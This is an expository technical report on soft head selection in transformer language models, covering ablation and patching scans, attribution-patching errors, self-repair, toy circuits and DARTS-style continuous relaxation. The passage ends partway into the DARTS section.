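# Soft head selection: learning continuous weights over attention heads instead of ablating them one by one

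## Attention heads and the problem of choosing among them

Soft head selection is a family of methods for finding which attention heads in a transformer language model matter for a given task. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. Attention heads are small parallel units in a transformer that move information from one position in a text to another, and a model has hundreds or thousands of them. Soft head selection assigns each head a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the numbers together by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, while the model's own weights stay fixed. In *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) used these numbers to decide where in a model to insert information about a task. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025)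 used them to scale each head's own output.

### How a head computes its output

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model used in much of this research, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, consisting of heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every position separately. Each part computes a new vector from the one it receives and adds the two together. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The model predicts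 the next token from the residual stream at the last position, after the last layer.

Only the attention part lets one position influence another. At every position, a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key sets how much the first position takes from the second, and the value is what it takes. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

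$$\text{head} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $QK^\top$ contains a score for every pair of positions. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a range where, as Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain, gradients through the softmax do not vanish. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1: scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by $V$ then gives a weighted average of the value vectors. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

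Each row of the result is the head output at one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this output is a vector of 128 numbers, according to *AQUA* (2025), a paper on more efficient attention.

Textbook descriptions have the layer place its head outputs end to end and multiply the resulting long vector by a single output matrix $W_O$, which makes the heads look inseparable. Elhage and colleagues show that they are separable. If $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $W_O^h$ is the block of columns in $W_O$ that multiplies it, then

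$$W_O\begin{bmatrix}o_1\\ \vdots\\ o_H\end{bmatrix}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_O^h\,o_h$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, the outputs of a layer's 32 heads fill 32 × 128 = 4,096 entries, and $W_O$ splits into 32 blocks of 128 columns each. The attention part of the layer therefore adds 32 separate vectors to the residual stream, and an experimenter can delete, shrink or replace one without changing the other 31. Papers differ on where they measure a head's output. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses "head output" for the vector after multiplication by the head's block of $W_O$. Park and colleagues take it before that multiplication, and the term has that meaning here too.

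The sum holds only within a layer. Later layers compute their own queries, keys and MLP outputs from the altered stream through nonlinear functions, so the effects of two changes on the final answer need not add up. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, write the output scores of Llama-3.1-8B as a sum over all heads and MLP blocks, but they point out that the terms cover only direct contributions and leave out a head's effects through later layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a study of how models learn from their prompts, found that the damage from removing several heads at once did not equal the total of their separate contributions. One possible reason it gives is an MLP that relies on two heads but works reasonably well with either.

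### Prompts with and without examples

Much of the work on head selection concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, defined the few-shot setting as one in which the model is given a few demonstrations of a task when it runs, with no change to its weights. A few-shot prompt for antonyms might read "big: small, fast: slow, hot:", and a capable model continues with "cold". A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations. In the GPT-3 paper it could still include a written instruction, but Todd and colleagues use only the query. The query "hot:" alone doesn't indicate that the user wants an antonym. Across 57 simple tasks, Park and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at 9.85% with zero-shot prompts and 76.76% with ten examples.

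The examples must therefore leave some trace inside the model, and the head outputs at the last token are a good place to look for it because the model predicts its answer from that position. The last token may be the same colon whether the task is antonyms or translation, so the information that distinguishes the tasks has to come from earlier positions, and heads are the components that carry information between positions. Todd and colleagues found that the heads with the strongest effect on few-shot answers attend mainly to the example outputs ("small" and "slow" in the prompt above). Averaging a head's last-token output over many few-shot prompts for the same task should cancel the effect of the particular words and keep what the prompts share. This average is the head's task embedding for that task.

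Todd and colleagues tested whether such averages could replace the examples. In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers of 16 heads, they picked the ten heads with the largest measured effect, summed their average outputs (each after projection) and added the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model processed a zero-shot prompt. Accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the entire residual stream at one layer raised it only to 9.5%. They scored the model only on questions that it answered correctly with ten examples, so the percentages measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector recovers. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) builds a vector of this kind for understanding negated sentences.

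Ten well-chosen heads had a far larger effect than a whole layer's state. Park and colleagues picked heads at random in a zero-shot run and replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from a ten-example run. Accuracy varied greatly depending on which heads they picked.

### What it means for a head to matter

Researchers can test what a head does by ablation or activation patching. In ablation, they replace the head's output with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and measure how much worse the model performs. In activation patching, they replace the head's output in one run with its output from a run on another prompt, and measure how much the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching allows finer control. If one prompt begins "The Colosseum is in" and the other "The Louvre is in", only the landmark differs,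 so a patch that changes the answer suggests that the patched component handles the landmark. Zeroing the same component could hurt performance for many other reasons, including that the component helps the model process English at all.

These experiments can answer several questions, and "which heads matter?" may mean any of them.

Heads are necessary for a task if the model fails without them. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the necessity of two groups of heads in 12 models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Function-vector heads, identified by Todd and colleagues, have an average output that conveys the task. Because the two groups behave somewhat alike, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each while sparing the top heads of the other. Removing function-vector heads still cut few-shot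 accuracy severely. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing heads at random. The ranking depended on the measure, though. When Yin and Steinhardt instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, induction heads mattered more in most of the models.

A set of heads is **sufficient** if the model can still do the task when all other heads are ablated, or if restoring that set alone repairs a run on a corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show how sufficiency differs from necessity. In both, heads A and B feed a component C. If C requires both inputs, breaking either head breaks the behavior, but restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't repair it, so each head is necessary but not sufficient. If C can work from either input, restoring one head repairs the behavior,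 but breaking only one does no harm, so each head is sufficient but not necessary.

Real models contain plenty of redundancy of the either-input kind. Nam and colleagues found several sparse sets of heads in the same model that could each support a task, with little overlap between them, so a task may not have a unique set of heads. Researchers often show by patching that changing a set of heads is enough to change the behavior, then present that set as the mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that other sets might have done just as well.

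An engineer who wants better answers may care only about where a change to the model helps, and a head can be a good place for such a change without having much to do with how the model ordinarily performs the task. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, where they tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads more truthful. They began with the 16 heads whose outputs best allowed a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed steering vector to these heads worked much better than adding one to 16 random heads. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of fine-tuning the attention output matrices throughout the model. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were about as effective on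 their own. The steering result is therefore weak evidence that truthfulness resides in the chosen 16.

So the original 16 seemed important largely because the first intervention was weak. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned, similarly, that a successful edit to an MLP layer does not show that the edited location was necessary or the best one available.

### Too many subsets to try

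Whichever meaning a researcher has in mind, selecting heads means deciding yes or no for each one, so $N$ heads allow $2^N$ subsets. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with 32 heads each. That makes 1,024 heads and $2^{1024}$ subsets, or about $10^{308}$. (Groups of four heads share their keys and values, but each head has its own query and output, so each counts separately.) Fixing the size of the set in advance still leaves about $6 \times 10^{34}$ ways to pick 16 heads out of 1,024. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 in all.

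Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *BOSCH*, where they tried to save memory by restricting a fixed share of a model's heads to a window of nearby tokens while harming its performance as little as possible. Formally, they looked for a list $z$ of $N$ zeros and ones, with the required share of zeros, that minimizes the model's loss $\mathcal{L}(z)$. Each evaluation of the loss takes several seconds, and they report that general-purpose search methods for such problems become impractical beyond roughly 50 yes-or-no variables.

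Ghaddar and colleagues argue that scoring and ranking every head once, then converting as many as the budget requires, fails because a head's behavior can change once other heads have changed. Their method searches in stages and evaluates candidates on the partly converted model. With three quarters of the heads converted in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored 72.7 on a test of finding facts in long texts, compared with 64.9 for the best of six fixed rankings and 99.1 for the unmodified model. The method also converted some heads when the target was half of them but left those same heads unconverted at higher targets. A fixed ranking can't do this because raising the target only adds heads to those already selected.

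Most methods for large models avoid testing every subset of heads in one of two ways. A one-at-a-time scan scores each head separately, leaving the others in their normal state, and then ranks them. For Llama-3.1-8B this takes 1,024 scores instead of $10^{308}$ trials, but two heads that can substitute for each other may both look dispensable. Soft head selection learns weights for all the heads together. It replaces each yes-or-no decision with a continuous weight between 0 and 1, which is called a continuous relaxation, and gradient descent adjusts each weight given the current values of the others. The result is 1,024 fractions, so anyone who wants a definite set of heads still has to choose a cutoff.

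## Scoring heads one at a time by ablation, patching and gradients

One-at-a-time scans differ in their starting run and in how they measure each head's effect. A scan can start from a run in which the model succeeds and measure how much performance drops when each head is removed, or start from a run in which the model fails and measure how much performance improves when each head is restored. The experimenter can rerun the model for every head or estimate all the effects together from gradients. These choices give four procedures: single-head ablation, a gradient estimate of ablation, the patching scan and attribution patching.

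### Removing one head

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ran one of the first systematic ablation scans. They used an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per attention layer, and BERT, a Google model for analysing text, with 12 layers of 12 heads. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a mask variable $\xi_h$, normally equal to 1. For each head in turn, they set the mask to 0, ran the model on the test set, compared its score with the intact model's and restored the mask. With $N$ heads, this takes $N+1$ passes over the test set, or 145 for BERT.

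Only eight of the 96 heads in the part of the translation model that reads the source sentence changed translation quality significantly when removed, and four of those eight removals improved it. The effects correlated above 0.5 with those on a second test set from a different domain, so they were not just accidents of one test set. Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". That qualification is important because cutting one layer of the translation model down to its single best head lowered quality by 13.56 points from 36.05 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares translations with human ones.

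To find out how many heads they could remove together, they needed a ranking, and for this they used a gradient instead of the scan:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_x\left|o_h(x)^\top\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial o_h(x)}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on example $x$, $o_h(x)$ is the head's output, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over examples. The derivative measures how fast the loss changes as $\xi_h$ starts to move away from 1, and $I_h$ uses this slope to approximate the effect of setting $\xi_h$ to 0. Scoring all the heads takes one forward pass (an ordinary run) and one backward pass (which computes the gradients) per example.

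Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%, lowest scores first. They could remove 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply after that. Removing heads in gradient order worked better than following the order from the ablation scan, even though the gradient only approximates an ablation. The absolute value may explain this, because it keeps $I_h$ large for a head that helps on some examples and hurts on others, even when ablating that head barely changes the test-set score.

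### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree because a head's output has a constant part (its average) and a part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. If a head produces nearly the same vector on every prompt and later layers have adapted to it in training, zero ablation may do great damage while mean ablation does almost none. Kadem and Zheng recommend mean ablation because it is less likely to create internal states that never occur in normal use.

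The result of mean ablation depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. Averaging a head's output over few-shot prompts for one task gives the head's task embedding, so replacing the output with this average preserves the task information. Using an average over unrelated text removes that information. A head that conveys only the task's identity would therefore seem useless with the first average and possibly essential with the second.

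A further source of disagreement is normalization. Before the model turns the final residual stream into token scores, it divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length, in a step known as LayerNorm. (Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, with the same effect.) Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains grows. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the result for a head with nothing after it except this step:

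$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The logit is the model's raw score for the correct token, and a head's direct effect (DE) is the part of that score that comes straight from the head's own output. Suppose the logit is 10 and the ablation removes all of a head's direct effect of 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. If a harsher ablation raises the ratio to 1.06, the change is 0.60 − 0.53 = +0.07, which makes a helpful head seem harmful.

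Rushing and Nanda saw this in Pythia-160M, a small open model, when they examined one late head on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 98.75% of those tokens with mean ablation, on all of them with zero ablation, and on 90.66% with resample ablation, which substitutes the head's output from an unrelated text. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. Zero ablation was not always this extreme, but readers can interpret an ablation score clearly only if they know which replacement was used.

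### Restoring one head in a corrupted prompt

Todd and colleagues found their ten function-vector heads with a scan that starts from prompts on which the model fails. They made these prompts by shuffling the example answers in few-shot prompts, which keeps the words and format but no longer reveals the task. For example, the antonym prompt "big: small, fast: slow, hot:" might become "big: slow, fast: small, hot:", where the pairs don't show a consistent relation.

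For each task, they first ran the model on 100 intact ten-example prompts and averaged every head's last-token output, which gave the task embeddings $\bar o_h^{\,t}$. They then ran it on 25 shuffled prompts and recorded the probability of the correct answer $y$. Finally they repeated each shuffled run once per head, with that head's output replaced by its task embedding. The head's causal indirect effect (CIE) on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ is the gain in probability:

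$$\text{CIE}_h(\tilde p)=P(y\mid \tilde p,\;o_h:=\bar o_h^{\,t})-P(y\mid \tilde p)$$

They averaged this over prompts and over 18 tasks to get each head's average indirect effect (AIE), then ranked the heads by AIE. They patched the output after projection, but the result is the same because the projection is linear. The average favours heads that help with many tasks, because if a head helps with only one, its effect is divided by 18.

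The final step accounts for nearly all the runs. GPT-J has 448 heads, so patching each one on 25 prompts for each of 18 tasks takes 201,600 runs, compared with 1,800 for the averages and 450 for the baselines. The same design would need 460,800 patched runs for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

The scan ranks the heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. Todd and colleagues added heads to GPT-J's function vector until accuracy began to level off on most tasks, at about ten heads. For larger models, they increased the number roughly in proportion to the model's total number of heads, using 20 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The shuffled prompts also didn't hide the task completely. GPT-J still answered 39.1% of them correctly across six tasks, so some heads probably carried part of the task information before any patch.

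### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the patched runs with an estimate. Let $M$ be the quantity of interest, such as the probability of the correct answer, $o_h$ the head's output in the starting run, and $o_h^{\text{new}}$ the output that a patch would put in its place. The estimated effect of the patch is

$$\hat\Delta_h=\left(o_h^{\text{new}}-o_h\right)^\top\frac{\partial M}{\partial o_h}$$

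with the gradient taken in the starting run. The formula treats the rest of the network as a straight line: it multiplies the size of the change by the slope at the start. If the replacement is the zero vector and $M$ is the loss, the result is $-o_h^\top\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial o_h$, which is the quantity inside Michel and colleagues' proxy, apart from the sign. Their proxy is thus attribution patching for zero ablation.

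One backward pass gives the gradients for all heads. According to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), scoring any number of components on a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In Todd and colleagues' design, 450 backward passes would replace 201,600 patched runs. The reduction is even greater for smaller components such as neurons. In the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, far too many to patch separately.

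In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) checked the estimate against full patching on all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The model saw three solved examples and then had to continue an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA followed by B. For each head, the researchers patched its average output over intact prompts into prompts with a scrambled pattern, then compared the measured effect with the formula's estimate. The estimated and measured effects had a Pearson correlation of .983 but a Spearman correlation of only .60. The two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, 90% of the top 50 and 91% of the top 150.

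Both correlations can hold because Pearson correlation compares sizes and Spearman correlation compares ranks. A few heads with very large effects dominate the Pearson correlation, whereas in the Spearman correlation the step from rank 4,000 to 4,001 counts as much as the step from 1 to 2. Suppose six heads have true effects of 0.40, 0.20, 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, and the estimates are 0.38, 0.22, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. The two important heads still rank first and second, but the order of the four negligible ones is reversed. The Pearson correlation is 0.997 and the Spearman correlation is 0.43. If most heads in a large model have effects near zero, small errors can reorder most of the ranking without changing the top. Pinier and colleagues accordingly used the estimate to select top heads but warned that the complete rankings are not interchangeable. They ran this check on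 only one model.

Attribution patching was less accurate in other tests. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared its estimates with true patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five heads with the largest true effects in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was about 20% of the full range of effects on a task that requires working out which of two people a sentence refers to, and 53% on recalling facts. In GPT-2, the head with the seventh-largest true effect ranked 27th by estimated effect, because the gradient estimate was less than a quarter of the true effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to the connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were typically about twice as large as the true effects.

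Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which the estimate can miss an important component. In saturation, the starting point lies on a flat stretch of a nonlinear function, so the estimate is close to zero even though the true effect is not. For example, once one token has nearly all the weight in an attention head, the softmax barely responds to a small change, though a large change could shift the weight elsewhere. In cancellation, a component's direct effect on the answer and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so a small error in either can distort the total. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the true total is 0.05, but overstating the size of the indirect effect by 5% gives an estimate of 0.0025.

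Kramár and colleagues address both problems by recomputing the softmax exactly for changed queries and keys, and by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time to reduce cancellations. They then run real patches on the components with the highest estimates, which removes false positives with modest extra computation. Zhang and Wang add a second-order term, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the head's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. On the Llama-3.1-8B task with two people, this correction, applied in five small steps, reduced the error from 20% to 3.5%. On factual recall, the error fell only from 53% to 49%. Even an accurate estimate only reproduces the result of patching one head while the others stay as they are, and that result can mislead when heads depend on one another.

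### Two heads in a toy model

The two small circuits from the previous section, one that needs both of its heads and one that works with either, can be written as formulas. Let $a$ and $b$ say how much of their useful output heads A and B deliver, from 0 (ablated or corrupted) to 1 (normal), and let $M$ be the model's performance:

$$M_{\text{both}}=ab\qquad\qquad M_{\text{either}}=a+b-ab$$

In both formulas, performance is 1 when both heads work and 0 when neither does. When only one head works, $M_{\text{both}}$ is 0 and $M_{\text{either}}$ is 1. An ablation scan starts at $a=b=1$ and lowers one value to 0, while a patching scan starts at $a=b=0$ and raises one value to 1.

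| Scores for head A (head B gets the same) | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating A alone | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Gradient estimate of that loss | $b = 1$ | $1-b = 0$ |
| Gain from patching A alone | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Gradient estimate of that gain | $b = 0$ | $1-b = 1$ |
| Change when both heads change together | 1 | 1 |

The ablation scan finds two heads that the model needs together but misses two that can replace each other, and the patching scan does the reverse. The gradient estimates are exact in all four cases because each formula is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed. More accurate gradients would therefore not fix these misses, and Zhang and Wang's correction for a single head would be zero here.

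Single-head scores omit the interaction between heads. When both heads are needed, their joint gain is 0 + 0 + 1, where the last term belongs to the pair and to neither head alone. When either head is enough, the joint gain is 1 + 1 − 1. Zhang and Wang write these interactions as cross terms $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$ between heads $i$ and $j$. They leave the cross terms out because single-head rankings don't use them, and because the computation needed to cover every pair grows with the square of the number of heads.

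Adding a third head, C, with a small contribution of its own shows how this distorts selection. Suppose performance is $0.9(a+b-ab)+0.1c$. An ablation scan scores A and B at 0 and C at 0.1, so it ranks the least important head first. A patching scan scores A and B at 0.9 and C at 0.1. A researcher choosing two heads by their patching scores would take A and B and reach 0.9, but A and C would reach 1.0.

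Scores of exactly zero are an extreme case. If a shuffled prompt leaves each of two needed heads at 0.3, performance starts at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Patching A alone raises it to 0.30, a gain of 0.21, while patching both raises it to 1, a gain of 0.91. Both heads then get nonzero scores, but the scores add up to only 0.42, less than half of the joint gain.

### Self-repair in real models

Language models often behave like the circuit in which either head suffices. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct effect on the predicted token and by ablation. For most prompts and layers, ablation showed the smaller effect. They had expected it to show at least as large an effect, since removing a layer should also damage the later layers that use its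 output. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain these backups.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same thing, which they called self-repair, in single heads on ordinary text. They defined it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3, and an ablation scan captures less than half of the head's contribution. Across a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair, which also appeared in later layers of other model families.

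The repair was usually partial, and it varied too much from token to token for a fixed correction to undo it. On some tokens the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the LayerNorm rescaling described above, which involves no backup component. A low ablation score therefore doesn't prove that another head does the same job. In the toy model, head B's output stays the same when A is removed, whereas in self-repair, later components of a real model can change their output in response. The ablation scan underestimates the removed head's importance in both cases.

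Evidence for heads that are useful only together is thinner. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of scan to TabPFN, a small transformer for tables of numbers with three heads per layer. On one task, patching gave all three heads similar peak effects, between 0.20 and 0.23 standard deviations, while ablation gave one head 0.076 and the other two about 0.015. That head's ablation effect was greatest in the first layer, but its patching effect was greatest six layers later. The scans disagree, as in the toy model, but the experiment doesn't show that interactions between heads are the reason, and TabPFN is not a language model.

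Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, measured more directly how much a single-head ranking can miss. They looked for the heads through which Pythia-410M, a model with 384 heads, responds to the number of times a symbol appears in its prompt. They built a set one head at a time, testing every candidate together with the heads already in the set. A set could score up to 1 for how much of the response disappeared when they ablated it, plus up to 1 for how well patching it reproduced the response. Across three arrangements of the symbols, these sets scored 1.41, 1.83 and 1.69. Sets of the same size taken from a ranking by single-head patching scored 1.29, 1.70 and 1.52, roughly 90% as high. Part of the gap may arise because the ranking used only patching, while the search also rewarded ablation effects.

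### Checking a ranking by removing many heads

Researchers can check the scores from a one-at-a-time scan by removing the top-ranked heads together, in growing numbers, and seeing whether performance falls faster than when they remove random heads. This cumulative ablation needs only a few dozen passes over the test set, and it reveals interchangeable heads. In the toy model, a patching scan ranks heads A and B at the top. Removing A alone changes nothing, but removing B as well takes performance to zero.

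Pinier and colleagues applied this test to 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-70B, zeroing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, 2.4% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Removing 800 heads reduced it to zero. Averaged over all models, removing the top-ranked heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads, with the largest difference at 12.5% of heads removed. Other rankings did worse on this test. Ranking heads by their similarity to human brain activity gave a peak difference of 12.8 points, and removing the heads that attended most to the odd symbol out did less harm on average than removing random heads. The random sets matched the number of heads removed but not their distribution over layers, so part of the gap may reflect which layers the top heads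 are in.

The test's results can also be unclear. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used gradient attribution to find heads that had become active when models were trained to reason, then zeroed about five to ten of them. The score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest fell from 30.0 to 26.6 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but rose from 40.0 to 53.3 in a 7-billion-parameter model. The contest has only 30 questions, so the drop amounts to one answer and the rise to four.

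Removing the top-ranked heads shows that they matter as a group, but not that the scan found every head that matters. Removing heads from the bottom of the ranking, as Michel and colleagues did, tests directly for missed heads. If an ablation scan has ranked two interchangeable heads last, performance collapses as soon as both are removed. Kramár and colleagues set aside the high-scoring components and patch random subsets of the rest to put a statistical bound on how large any missed effects could be. A random half of the remaining heads includes both members of a given pair about a quarter of the time.

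Another remedy is to recompute the scores after each removal, as *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recommends, because each removal can change the scores of the remaining heads. Once A is gone, an ablation scan gives B a score of 1. Removing ten of 1,024 heads this way would take 10,195 ablation tests, so *Greedy-Gnorm* uses gradients instead. Recomputing the scores does not help a patching scan when two heads are both needed. Restoring A or B alone produces no gain, so the scan gives no reason to keep either one restored for a second round, in which the other would score 1. An ablation scan would find both heads, and so would a test that restores them together, but 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs.

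## How DARTS turns a discrete choice into weights that gradient descent can learn

The idea of adjusting all heads together, instead of testing them singly or in pairs, comes from neural architecture search, the automatic design of neural networks. Designing a network also involves many choices that affect one another. In *DARTS* (short for differentiable architecture search), Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) replaced each choice with a weighted mixture of the options and learned the weights by gradient descent. In *Soft Injection of Task Embeddings Outperforms Prompt-Based In-Context Learning*, an early paper on inserting task embeddings into heads, Park and Rhee (2025) name DARTS and Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors as their two inspirations.

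### An operation for every connection

Liu and colleagues built image classifiers by stacking copies of a small block called a cell. A cell has 14 connections, and each connection applies one of eight operations to the data passing along it. Four are convolutions, which slide a learned filter over the image, and two are pooling operations, which summarize each small patch by its maximum or average. The identity operation, also called a skip connection, passes the data on unchanged, and the zero operation blocks it.

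Even a small search of this kind can cover about $10^{18}$ architectures, according to Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*. Earlier searches proposed an architecture, trained it, measured its accuracy and used the result to propose another. Each trial produced one score and gave no direct indication of which connection to change. The two searches that Liu and colleagues cite as the best of their time took 2,000 GPU days with reinforcement learning and 3,150 with an evolutionary method. (A GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day.)

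### Replacing the choice with a mixture

DARTS runs all the operations on a connection at once and adds up their outputs with different weights. If $f_k(x)$ is the output of operation $k$ for input $x$, the connection's output is

$$m(x)=\sum_k p_k\,f_k(x),\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Each $s_k$ is a learned score, and $p_k$ is the weight that the softmax gives to operation $k$. (Liu and colleagues write the scores as α, but this report uses α for a head's mixing weight.) All the scores start at zero, so each of the eight operations starts with a weight of 1/8. The search learns two kinds of cell, one of which shrinks the image, so it has 2 × 14 × 8 = 224 scores. A slight change in any score slightly changes the network's output, so gradient descent can adjust all 224 together.

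Consider a single connection with three operations and an input of 2. The identity outputs 2, the zero operation outputs 0, and suppose that a convolution outputs 6. With equal weights, the mixture is (6 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2.67. Suppose also that the rest of the network works best when this connection delivers 3, so that the loss is $(m-3)^2$. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s_k}=p_k\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial m}\,\bigl(f_k(x)-m\bigr)$$

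Here the loss falls as $m$ rises, so gradient descent raises the score of any operation whose output is above the current mixture and lowers the others. The slopes of the loss with respect to the scores are −0.74 for the convolution, 0.15 for the identity and 0.59 for the zero operation. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights from 0.333 each to 0.358, 0.328 and 0.314, and the mixture rises to 2.81. Further steps bring the weights to 0.394, 0.318 and 0.288. The output is then 6 × 0.394 + 2 × 0.318 = 3.00, and the loss is zero.

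Apart from the factor $p_k$, this slope is the attribution-patching formula. DARTS, however, recomputes it after every step, with all the other connections at their latest settings.

### Two losses for two kinds of weights

The convolutions in the mixture have weights of their own, which Liu and colleagues had to train during the search. An architecture is only as good as the network it becomes after training, so they posed two nested problems:

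$$\min_s\ \mathcal L_{\text{val}}\bigl(w^*(s),s\bigr)\qquad\text{where}\qquad w^*(s)=\arg\min_w \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(w,s)$$

The inner problem is to find the network weights $w$ that minimize the loss on the training data for given scores $s$. The outer problem is to find the scores that minimize the loss on separate validation data when the network uses those weights. For image classification, Liu and colleagues set aside half of the training images as validation data.

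Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a network to completion before every change in the scores. They approximated it with a single training step, $w'=w-\xi\nabla_w\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(w,s)$, where $\xi$ is the size of the step. The gradient for the scores then has two terms:

$$\nabla_s\mathcal L_{\text{val}}(w',s)\;-\;\xi\,\nabla^2_{s,w}\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(w,s)\,\nabla_{w'}\mathcal L_{\text{val}}(w',s)$$

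The first term is the direct effect of the scores on the validation loss. The second estimates their indirect effect, because training with different scores produces different network weights. The algorithm alternates between updating the scores with this gradient and updating the network weights on the training data. Setting $\xi$ to zero removes the second term and makes the search faster.

A two-variable example from the DARTS paper shows how this shortcut can lead the search to the wrong answer. The training loss is $(w-s)^2$, so training always brings $w$ to $s$, and the validation loss is $sw-2s+1$. With $w=s$, the validation loss becomes $(s-1)^2$, which is lowest at $s=1$. If the search ignores how $w$ changes with $s$, the slope with respect to $s$ is $w-2$. The search therefore settles at $s=w=2$, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. With $\xi=0.5$, a single training step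 brings $w$ to $s$, and the search finds $s=1$.

### The final architecture and its cost

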